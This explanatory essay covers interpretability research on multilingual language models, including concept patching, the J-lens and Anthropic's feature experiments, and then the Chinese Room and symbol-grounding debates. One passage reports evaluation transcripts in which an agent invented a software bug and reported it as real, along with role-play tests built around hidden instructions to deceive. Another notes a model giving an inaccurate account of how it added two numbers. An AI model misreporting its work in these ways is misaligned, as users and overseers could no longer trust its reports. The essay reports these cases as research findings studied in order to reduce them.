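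Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, extended the approach to grammar. "The man near the cabinet" continues with "is", and "The men near the cabinet" with "are". The researchers trained a program to find a single direction a, of length 1, that controls this choice in English. If b is the hidden state for the first phrase and s the one for the second, the patch changes b only along that direction:

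b ← b + ((s − b) · a) a.

They then used the same direction, without further training, on the Italian equivalents, where the verb should change from *è* to *sono*. They tested three constructions in up to 15 languages and four small models. Directions learnt in one language worked significantly better in other languages than in control tests. One control kept the sentences but replaced "is" and "are" with arbitrary words, such as "dog" and "run", and another used a different construction.

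The effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar. This fits partly shared machinery better than completely separate machinery or one code that is identical for all languages. The finding is also more about grammar than meaning. The number of men is part of the sentence's meaning, but one of the three constructions concerns only where a sentence leaves a gap after a question word.

### States that may never occur naturally

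No ordinary text need produce the average of dozens of hidden states. Averaging also shortens vectors that point in different directions. If k states have length 1 and each pair has a cosine similarity of c, their average has length

√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k).

For five states with a similarity of 0.6, this is about 0.82. An unusual state might make the model fail, or make it produce the right word in a way it normally wouldn't. The patch also leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged, so traces of the skirt can remain. This is probably why Körner and colleagues found that patching within the same language pair often made answers slightly worse than no patch at all.

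Qian and Scherrer removed one way in which their averaged states were unnatural by stretching them back to the usual length, and the switch to English was just as strong. A failed patch remains hard to interpret, because the model may have the shared representation but be unable to process an unusual state. A success is harder to dismiss, because a damaged state would probably produce errors of all kinds rather than the intended noun, in the intended language, for many unrelated concepts. But success doesn't prove that the model normally uses the same process.

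### Would any network pass?

The more general objection rests on a proof by Sutter and colleagues that almost any network can appear to implement almost any algorithm if the map between its hidden states and the algorithm's steps is flexible enough. If patching can make an untrained network appear to understand sentences, then successful patching in a trained network seems to be little evidence that it understands them.

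The proof is about experiments in which the investigator trains such a map, and a flexible enough map can learn the task itself. In one task, the model had to name the person who receives something. The largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested began to learn this only after about 3,000 training steps, but their most flexible map gave nearly perfect results at every stage of training.

Concept patching uses no trained map that could supply *moulin*. The investigator copies or averages whole states and chooses only the layer and the position. The objection therefore doesn't apply to concept patching or to the averages that Qian and Scherrer used. It does apply in principle to the directions that Boguraev and colleagues trained, but a single direction has very little capacity to learn a task, and they tested theirs on languages not used in training.

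Sutter and colleagues themselves discuss testing on unfamiliar material as a defence. Their proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data and use it on new cases. Their flexible maps did badly when the people's names in the test sentences differed from those in training. They also found that linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely than flexible ones. This inclined them to think the information is encoded linearly, but they admit they can't justify this formally.

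The objection therefore does little to weaken the finding that content moves between languages. It is a bigger problem for detailed accounts of how the model translates, because several algorithms can produce the same patching result. The concept of a mill would transfer through a shared code biased towards English or a code with no bias towards any language, and it might also transfer through a set of separate translators whose contributions add up.

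## Tracing how content turns into words, reports and explanations

Concept patching shows that a model's later layers can use a concept taken from another language, but not how they turn it into words. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have tried to trace that process. Their work also offers evidence on whether a model has the content of its output before it has the words, and whether it uses the same content when asked to report or explain what it did.

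### Opposites in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a second network to imitate parts of it using units that are easier to interpret, which they call features. A feature might be active whenever a text mentions smallness, for example. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features contributed to which others and to the output. They then tested the graph by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

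One prompt asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, and the model answered "big", *grand* or 大. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness, and features that track the prompt's language helped select the word. The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a word like "little" in the language of the prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the word for "cold", and replacing the language features produced the same answer in another language.

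This is more specific than a successful patch, because it separates the operation (finding an opposite) from the word it applies to and from the output language. However, the shared features for largeness had stronger direct connections to the English word, while French and Chinese depended more on further features specific to those languages. This is consistent with a shared code biased towards English. The researchers estimated that the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

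### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a first line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they added "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green".

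A model that produces one token at a time can therefore prepare for a word several tokens away and write towards it. But in this experiment the model represented a word in advance, and "habit" was a candidate because of its sound. The result shows that the output can depend on something the model hasn't written yet, but not that this something is a meaning.

### Adding one way and explaining another

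When the model added 36 and 59, some features estimated the rough size of the sum, while others computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

Schools teach addition this way, and a model can learn to describe the method from the many texts that explain it. Learning to produce correct sums is a different task, and training doesn't require the method a model uses to match the one it describes. Here the model explained a correct way to add 36 and 59, but it had not added them that way, so a good explanation is poor evidence of how a model reached its answer.

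### A lens for words the model could say

The features in these graphs come from a trained network, and a person has to work out what each one stands for. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced a method that takes less work and automatically labels directions in the hidden states with words. It refines the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if the remaining layers did nothing.

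Suppose an investigator changes the hidden state h_ℓ at one position by a tiny amount. The final hidden states at that position and at later ones will change too, roughly in proportion. The matrix that relates the two changes is called a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts, over starting positions, and over the current and all later positions:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

This gives one matrix per layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then converts a hidden state into a score for each token:

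lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. If J_ℓ changed nothing, this would be the ordinary logit lens. The averaging is there to separate a concept from its use in one text. In a question about legs, a state that represents a spider may raise the score of "eight", but over many unrelated texts its most consistent effect should be to make words like "spider" more likely.

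Including later positions in the average also matters. Anthropic published invited comments on the work from outside researchers as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives the example of a text that mentions Michael Jordan. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but may well come up later, so it is useful for the model to make it available straight away.

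*J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, shows the same difference in a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. After the words "the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens gives "Spiders" as the top word from layer 22 to layer 24, while "spider" appears with the logit lens only after layer 26.

Each token t has a direction v_t in the hidden states, given by a row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough directions could reproduce almost any hidden state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the states that can be built from only a few of these directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. They chose 25 because about that many directions were typically active at once. The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in the hidden states. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, readable content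 begins a little over a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers the lens mostly shows the next word.

### Exchanging "spider" for "ant"

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, the researchers exchanged one word's direction for another's. If V is the matrix whose columns are the directions for the two words, the coordinates of the hidden state along them are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. The edit is

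h ← h + V(σ(c) − c),

where σ swaps the two coordinates. A state with 6 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 6 of "ant". Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays as it was.

Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers replaced the model's representation of "spider" with that of "ant", it answered "6". The method also worked on a planned rhyme. The model ended one couplet with "the coming fight", but when the researchers replaced the planned word "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the model had used the planned rhyme to choose the word before it.

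In the test most relevant to translation, a Chinese prompt asked for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big", "bigger" and "Chinese" alongside the Chinese answer. The researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", and the answer changed from 大 to 长 ("long"). "Long" isn't the opposite of "small" in either language, so the later layers evidently translated the edited content into Chinese.

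Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model "thinks in English" in some sense. But like the logit lens readings of Llama-2, this test can't distinguish an English pivot from a shared code biased towards English. Another difficulty, from Nanda's commentary, is that the directions for "big" and 大 are probably similar, so exchanging the English words may also exchange part of the Chinese ones.

### How often the exchange works

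The spider question takes two steps, from webs to a spider and then from the spider to its legs. On 50 such questions, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the exchange produced the answer that fits the replacement 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Exchanging the animals could succeed only because the direction for "spider" already contained some of "8". To test this, the researchers also exchanged the answers directly, "8" for "6", at different layers. If the animal's direction had worked only because it contained the answer, both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth. Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the layers.

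The J-lens selects directions for their effect on words, so Gurnee and colleagues also represented the unspoken step in another way. For 90 questions, they averaged the hidden states from several texts that implied the same concept, such as China, and subtracted the average for all the other concepts. They split the result into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Although the J-space part was much smaller, exchanging it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they exchanged the remainder but held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, its figure fell to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space in later layers.

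### One edit for several questions

A representation of France should be useful for more than one question. The researchers replaced it with the representation of China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same edit changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, asking four kinds of question about each. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

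The fact that one edit changed all the answers doesn't establish that they draw on one shared representation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that they do, because changing one of several independent copies could have altered only a single answer. But the edit covered every position in a range of layers, so it could have changed several separate copies at once if each overlapped with the direction for the word "France". These prompts also contain the word "France", so the edit may do little more than make the model continue as if the text had said "China". The two-step questions are better evidence that a model uses content it has inferred, because the edited word never appears in their text.

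Exchanges worked best for countries, whose directions were strongly active before the edit, and worst for number words, whose directions were weak. Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way that doesn't line up with the words for them.

### Writing Spanish while reporting French

The most informative experiment used passages in languages that the text never named. Each passage came with one of several tasks, and the researchers exchanged the direction for the passage's language with that for another. For a Spanish passage and an exchange with French, the results were:

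| Task | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | *Hola* | *Bonjour* |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted changes language | Yes | Yes |

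Over eight passages, the model's answers to questions about the language matched the edit on nearly every trial, but its continuations of the passage and its ability to notice the foreign sentence hardly changed. The word for the language appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so to an investigator who read only the hidden states, "Spanish" would have seemed as important for continuing the text as for naming the language.

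This rules out the simplest account, in which the model uses a single internal record of the language for every task. *J-Space* concludes that the model has at least two representations of which language the passage is in, or two routes for using that information. There is some doubt about what the second one is, because the researchers edited the hidden states only at the question's tokens and left the Spanish passage unedited. When continuing the passage, the model could attend to those unedited words, and each Spanish word it wrote would make the next one more likely to be Spanish. It could also have used the passage when naming the language, but its answer followed the edited state.

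A second experiment doesn't have this gap. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires some record of how many characters a line contains. When asked for the width of one passage, it answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens. The researchers then swapped every number in the forties for the corresponding one in the sixties, this time at all positions, and the answer became "65". When the model was asked for the number's first letter, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". But when the model was only continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap did not move the line breaks. The information that controls the line breaks must therefore have another form, which the model turns into a number word only when a task requires one.

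Both of these cases concern the form of a text. A passage about a coin in a box can be in Spanish or French, with lines of any width, and still say the same thing. The experiments show that a representation can be necessary for one output and irrelevant to another, even when both depend on the same information. Because they concern only form, they don't show that a model has two separate records of where the coin is. To find out whether a translation uses a shared representation, an investigator has to intervene while the model is translating, since the model may use something else to answer questions about the text.

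The same direction can have different roles at different layers. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache suggested a test in which the model read about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was then told either to name the country these implied or to name a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" direction in the earlier J-space layers, the model could still name France but failed to avoid it about five times as often. Removing the direction in later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

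### Removing the most active words

To find out which abilities depend on the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position in a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say. When they used the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but it could still judge sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage about as well as before. Its translations, summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

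The translation result fits the idea that content passes through these directions on its way to another language. But the J-lens also picks up words that the model may use later, so removing its directions could damage sentence planning as well as the representation of meaning. Translation was also only one of several tasks that require the model to compose an answer. Similarly, on factual questions, performance held up when the format was multiple-choice but not on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself.

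After the removal, the model could still judge whether a review was favourable, which requires some information about what the review says. So the J-space can't be the only place where a model represents content, unless the directions that remained were enough. The researchers say the J-space is needed when an intermediate result has to be available for whatever the text requires, but not when a practised procedure can use the information directly. They say they can't predict which of these a new task will involve.

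Removing the J-space reduced the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it could work through them in text than when it had to answer at once. Dehaene and Naccache had proposed a related test of whether a model needs the J-space to connect things across a gap. In some sequences the first word determines the last. For example, "river" always ends a sequence that begins with "violin". According to Dehaene and colleagues, preliminary results indicate that removing the J-space makes the last word harder to predict when other words separate it from the first, but not when the two are adjacent.

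### What the model can report

A model's reports of its thoughts seem to depend heavily on the J-space. Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the lens showed "Soccer", and when they replaced this with "Rugby", the model named rugby. In another test, they told the model that they might have put a thought into its hidden states, and added the direction for "lightning" while it read the question. The model produced the word only when it reached the point in its answer where it had to name the thought.

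Part of this success follows from the method, since the lens finds directions that make words more likely. The timing shows that the direction does more than raise the probability of saying "lightning" immediately. The researchers also tested directions that the lens had not selected. They took the hidden states that followed requests such as "Tell me about [concept]" and split them as they had for the two-step questions. The J-space part contained only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. An equally large edit that swapped the remainder did so in 5%.

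The addition example shows where such reports can go wrong. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, so a model may be able to report its intermediate results correctly. But the lens doesn't show how the model added 4 and 17, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's incorrect report was about how it added. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache compare this with people, who often invent explanations of their own behaviour. They add that there is still little evidence for a similar limit in the J-space.

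Gurnee and colleagues tested the connection in the other direction, by training a model's explanations and observing its behaviour. They interrupted transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work and trained it to write a reflection on the ethical principles that applied. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words connected with ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but made no difference to the original model. On a second test, of role-play with hidden instructions to deceive, removing the directions reversed only part of the improvement. The content that a model learns to use in explanations can evidently affect its other outputs, although this doesn't make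 the explanations accurate.

### One space or many useful directions

The commentators accept that some representations are unusually available for report and reasoning. They disagree more about how these representations are connected. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, most of whom work at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies possible AI consciousness, distinguish a set of accessible representations from a unified stream in which each one influences what enters next. Some directions might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with stories, with little interaction between them. The J-lens would find both kinds, since it picks out directions with large effects on words. Butlin and colleagues consider the evidence for a unified stream suggestive but incomplete.

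If many circuits read from the same directions, a single edit can change many outputs, as with France. This doesn't show whether those directions form a system, which matters for the idea of a common code. The lens returns a list of words without showing how they fit together. Gurnee and colleagues note that "spider", "legs" and "eight" could all be active without the readout showing how the model relates them. For the same reason, the lens could not distinguish "Louise called Abdel" from "Abdel called Louise". Butlin and colleagues suggest that a model may have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, neither of which has its own token.

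### The same tests on Qwen

All the main experiments used Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. Nanda and two junior colleagues repeated several of them on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with a J-lens computed from only 25 short texts. They count the multilingual test as a success, both for reading the English word and for changing the answer by swapping that word for another. In the test of reports, swapping words had a weak effect in the expected direction.

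Other results did not replicate in Qwen. Nanda thinks the poetry and arithmetic tests may have failed because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. In two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. He suspects that his questions were too easy. Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general idea of Frenchness with the request for a capital and reach Paris without first identifying France. He finds this explanation unlikely for Claude because swapping the intermediate step worked at earlier layers in that model.

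Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). These tokens appeared in the lens after ambiguous sentences, such as the pun "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat". When Nanda's team pushed the hidden states away from these tokens' directions, Qwen more often missed the joke and wrote about the health benefits of eggs. The team calls this finding preliminary, and such strong steering may have damaged the model in other ways. Still, it suggests that the lens can find a concept only if the vocabulary has a token for it, so the lens would miss this one in a model with mostly English tokens.

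### Concepts longer than one token

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, August 2026) extended the method to concepts that take more than one token, such as "black hole". In one example, Llama 3.1 8B has to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unspoken step is "black hole". The J-lens shows only "black", which could equally be the start of "black coffee".

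In the Concept Lens, the model first receives the original sentence and a word from the J-lens, such as "black", and completes it in several ways. To score each candidate, the researchers put it into a fixed text with an instruction to remember the concept, followed by the statement that the capital of France is Paris. They record the hidden states during that statement and subtract the usual values at those positions, so that what remains should come from the remembered concept. The score depends on how closely the remaining direction matches the original hidden state.

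They tested the method on 2,400 sentences in each of five open models with between 8 and 70 billion weights. Starting from the J-lens, it ranked the right concept among the top ten in 36.6% of cases on average, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method that uses a fixed list of concepts. Starting from a related lens, it reached 54.5%. The test was fairly lenient because success at any middle layer counted. The main weakness was the first stage. When they added the right concept to the candidates, the method ranked it in the top ten at least 80% of the time.

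Because the model sees the original sentence again in the first stage, it could solve the puzzle afresh and propose "black hole" even if the hidden state contained no such concept. The scoring stage is meant to guard against this by ignoring the probability the model assigned to each proposal. Gong and colleagues also swapped the directions for whole concepts and found that the answers shifted towards ones that fit the replacements.

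In one of their examples, a model's answer left out a contradiction that the Concept Lens found. They gave the model two versions of a puzzle about people's ages, one consistent and one contradictory, and it answered both times that Noor was the youngest. The Concept Lens found "youngest person" in the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" in the other.

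## Whether an internal representation of meaning is enough for understanding

John Searle aimed the best-known argument against machine understanding at programs that already had an intermediate semantic representation. In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had a script, an outline of what normally happens in restaurants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Schank used "understand" to mean that a program could build a linked chain of concepts representing the events. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) didn't dispute that the programs worked this way, but he argued that they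 understood nothing. Finding such a representation in a language model therefore doesn't by itself answer his argument.

### The man and the rules

Searle imagines being locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching it to the first, and then a third, with rules for choosing which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, and from outside they look as good as the answers he gives about English stories. But he finds it obvious that he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese.

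His target is what he calls strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument in three steps:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

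In 1984 he gave a broader argument, which is meant to explain why the man in the room fails to understand:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they operate on symbols by shape alone (syntax).
2. Minds have contents, which means that their states are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore running a program is not enough for having a mind.

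Searle concluded only that running the right program isn't enough for thinking, a narrower claim than its reputation suggests. He thought machines can think, since he counted brains as machines, and he allowed that Martians made of different stuff might think too.

The first premise has two readings. A programmer can specify every operation in Cohn-Gordon's chess program as a change to some bits, without mentioning chess. The program is formal in that sense, but the bits still stand for a black pawn on e5. The philosopher Georges Rey argued more generally that symbols can have a meaning even if the rules for manipulating them don't refer to it. David Chalmers parodied the argument by reasoning that a recipe is only syntax and syntax isn't enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe could never produce a crumbly cake. A running program, like a cook at work, is a physical process with causes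 and effects, and the two sides dispute whether such a process can have states with meaning. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, whose support is the man's failure to understand Chinese.

### Who would have to understand

The systems reply accepts that the man in Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese but holds that the whole system does, including the rules, the paper and the stored symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that a certain symbol means "hamburger".

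This answer assumes that a part of a person can't understand something that the person doesn't. Jack Copeland questioned this assumption by suggesting that parts of our brains may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve them ourselves. David Cole pointed out that if someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers would not describe Searle. If running the program creates anyone who understands Chinese, it isn't Searle, so his not understanding Chinese is poor evidence that nobody does.

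Searle's best response is that his critics have no independent reason to believe in this second understander. Their only evidence is that the system has the right inputs and outputs with a program in between. He argues that, on those grounds, a stomach would understand too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

The findings about hidden states give Searle's critics more evidence. Othello-GPT's record of the board, for example, meets Harding's three requirements for a representation reasonably well. No one has found a state in a stomach that represents the hamburger, rightly or wrongly, as burnt and guides what the stomach does next. This principled difference answers the comparison with the stomach. But it concerns representation, and Searle could accept that the network has an accurate internal board and still deny that anything there understands Othello.

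### Cameras and arms

According to the robot reply, a computer's symbols might acquire meaning if it controlled a robot that sees with a camera and hammers nails, because the symbols would then be connected to real things. Searle first notes that proponents of this reply concede his point by making understanding depend on something besides manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before. Searle's answer would also apply to a model like LLaVA, which turns patches of a picture into more lists of numbers.

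Jerry Fodor agreed that a program alone isn't enough, but objected that Searle had tested only one kind of causal connection between symbols and the world, one that runs through a little man. The failure of that connection doesn't show that every other kind would fail. Fodor seems right. Because the man doesn't know where the symbols come from, he doesn't know what they are about, but they could still be about something. Similarly, a person can know what they are looking at even though no single cell in their visual system does.

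### One code for two languages

Suppose the rules convert every story, Chinese or English, into numbered cards from a single set before producing an answer. Both "hamburger" and its Chinese equivalent become card 417. Searle would soon learn what the Chinese word means, but only because he already knows what a hamburger is. If the stories were in Chinese and Finnish and he could read neither, he could learn from the cards which words have the same meaning, but not what they refer to.

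On Searle's view, a language model handles every language, including English, the way the man in the Chinese room handles Chinese, by manipulating symbols without understanding them. A code shared across languages is therefore more syntax. A successful concept patch, in which a state taken from Spanish and Polish makes the model write the French word *moulin*, only moves numbers from one run to another, so these experiments don't refute his argument.

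However, they make one of Searle's descriptions less apt. He writes that the Chinese part of the man knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". In a model with a code shared across languages, the output depends less on the shape of the words than on something that translations have in common. The natural candidate is their meaning, but it could also be similar patterns in how people use the words. Deciding between these requires a theory of what gives an internal state its meaning.

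### Without the rule book

The Chinese room may persuade people mainly because it is easy to picture. In *Understanding Is Not a Scalar*, Kim distinguishes thought experiments that depend on the structure of a situation from those that depend on an image of how something works. The trolley problem depends on structure, since deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one is just as hard if the trolley is a self-driving car. The Chinese room depends on the image of a man turning pages. According to Kim, this image assumes that somebody wrote the rules in advance, for separate symbols with no built-in similarity to each other, and that nothing in the room has access to what sort of content it is processing.

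Trained networks don't fit the first assumption. Besides the Othello board, Kim cites a small transformer trained to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. It learned a method based on Fourier transforms that nobody had put into the data or the design. Kim compares such systems to a person who has only a Chinese rule book but gives sensible answers to Japanese questions. The book would have to capture something deeper than the surface patterns of Chinese.

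The evidence against the second assumption is weaker. When an Anthropic researcher inserted concepts into the hidden states of several models and asked the models about them, the best model identified the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. A study of 21 open models found no sign that a model's answers about language reflected privileged access to its own probabilities.

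Kim doesn't claim to refute Searle, and Searle's argument never required a book of fixed rules. Searle considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, and imagined the man running it by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes. The man could also calculate a transformer's output by hand and still not know what the numbers were about. The calculation takes roughly two arithmetic steps per weight for each token, so for a model with 8 billion weights, he would need about 500 years per token if he did one step per second without a break.

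The change of picture matters more for how far we should trust our intuition. Paul and Patricia Churchland imagined someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. This is a mistake, because the magnet moves far too slowly to produce visible waves. Imagining a man who spends five centuries on one token may be an equally bad guide to what a fast and very large computation can do. This weakens the support for Searle's third premise but doesn't show that the premise is false. To show that, his critics need an account of where meaning comes from.

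### From words to things

In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad called this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary would find each word defined only by other Chinese words. They might eventually decipher the definitions if they already spoke another language, but they could not learn a first language this way. Harnad proposed connecting some basic symbols to an ability to recognise things by the senses. A system that could recognise horses and stripes could then learn the word "zebra" from a description. He later argued that even a robot grounded in this way would lack the feeling of understanding.

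Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the problem to language models in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages so well that one day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give useful help, because it has never been able to connect the words to bears and sticks.

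The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction doesn't apply well to current chatbots, which were trained on far more text about bears than two islanders would ever write and can give sensible advice. The claim about meaning is that the form of a language doesn't determine what its words refer to, and good advice from a chatbot doesn't refute that. The invented languages with three colours and three shapes illustrate this, because swapping the words for red and blue left their statistics unchanged. If every language in the world had this symmetry, a code shared by all of them would have it too.

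### What assertions can and can't reveal

William Merrill and colleagues studied a related question mathematically in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021). They asked how much a learner could work out from assertions, such as a line in a computer program stating that x equals y. Someone who never runs the program can still learn from that line that x and y have the same value.

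In the formal model, the learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the oracle is always right. After finitely many questions, the learner has to turn each expression e into a representation μ(e). A fixed procedure δ, which can't consult the oracle, must then use these representations to judge sameness in any context κ:

δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = "same" if and only if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧,

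where ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in context κ. One choice of μ and δ has to work for every language in a given class.

This is possible if every expression has a value that never depends on context. The learner goes through all strings in a fixed order and represents e by the first string with the same value as e. "2 + 2" and "8 / 2" might both become "4", and δ only has to check whether two representations are identical.

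The task can become impossible if values can depend on context. Suppose the context is a number, and the languages differ only in the threshold below which "it is small" is true. One language has no threshold, so the sentence is always true. A learner of that language must stop making queries at some point, having tried numbers no higher than, say, 1,000. It would have received the same answers in a language with a threshold of 1,001, so it produces the same representation for both. δ must then return the same value for the number 1,001 in both languages, although the sentence is true in the first and false in the second.

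The proof is less damaging to language models than it may seem, because it requires perfect judgments in every context, for a whole class of languages, from representations formed before the context is known. A transformer processes an expression together with its context and only has to be right most of the time. But real text is a poorer source than the oracle, since people write false things and leave most comparisons unstated.

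The possibility result doesn't solve the grounding problem either. A successful learner could put "the morning star" and "the evening star" in one group without connecting either phrase to a planet. It would know which expressions belong together, which is all Searle could learn from the numbered cards for Chinese and Finnish. Merrill and colleagues' theorem is about whether expressions mean the same thing, while the octopus example is about what they refer to, so neither half of the theorem settles whether the octopus could know what a coconut is.

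### A place among other concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that reference matters less than others in this debate suppose. Many meaningful words have no clear referent, and a concept may get its meaning from its role among other concepts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state might represent kiwis because it connects to states for "bird" and "flightless", each of which has its own connections.

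This theory fits the experiments on shared codes well. If the states for *fleur* and 花 affect later layers in much the same way, they have much the same role and so, on this view, much the same meaning. Anthropic's edit that replaced France with China, which changed the answers to several questions, also looks like a change of role.

A word's role may be most of what there is to know about "justice" or "seven", but it seems insufficient for "red". In the artificial colour language, the two swapped words have identical roles, yet only one refers to the colour of blood. Real languages are less symmetrical because people write about blood and the sky. This gives colour words different roles, but it doesn't explain why a role connects to one colour in the world.

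### Resemblance

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, thinks that the pattern of relations can supply this connection. A hidden state for "dog" has nothing in common with a dog. But the way a model organises its states for dogs, wolves and cars may resemble the way the animals and vehicles themselves are related. Kim writes the condition as

R_Z(f(a), f(b)) ≈ R_W(a, b),

where f assigns an internal state to each thing, R_W is a relation between things, such as distance, and R_Z is the corresponding relation between states. Places give a real example. In Llama-2, which was trained only on text, Gurnee and Tegmark found hidden states from which they could read geographic coordinates with a linear probe.

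Suppose the towns P, Q and R lie on a straight road, with 10 km between each neighbouring pair. If a model's states have the same spacing, they fit the road equally well with P and R exchanged. If the distances are instead 10 km and 15 km, states with matching spacing fit in only one way. In a rich enough world, most such ambiguities should disappear, which is a good reply to the colour example. However, a road in another country might also have three towns with the same spacing. The states would resemble both roads, so resemblance alone doesn't make them about the first.

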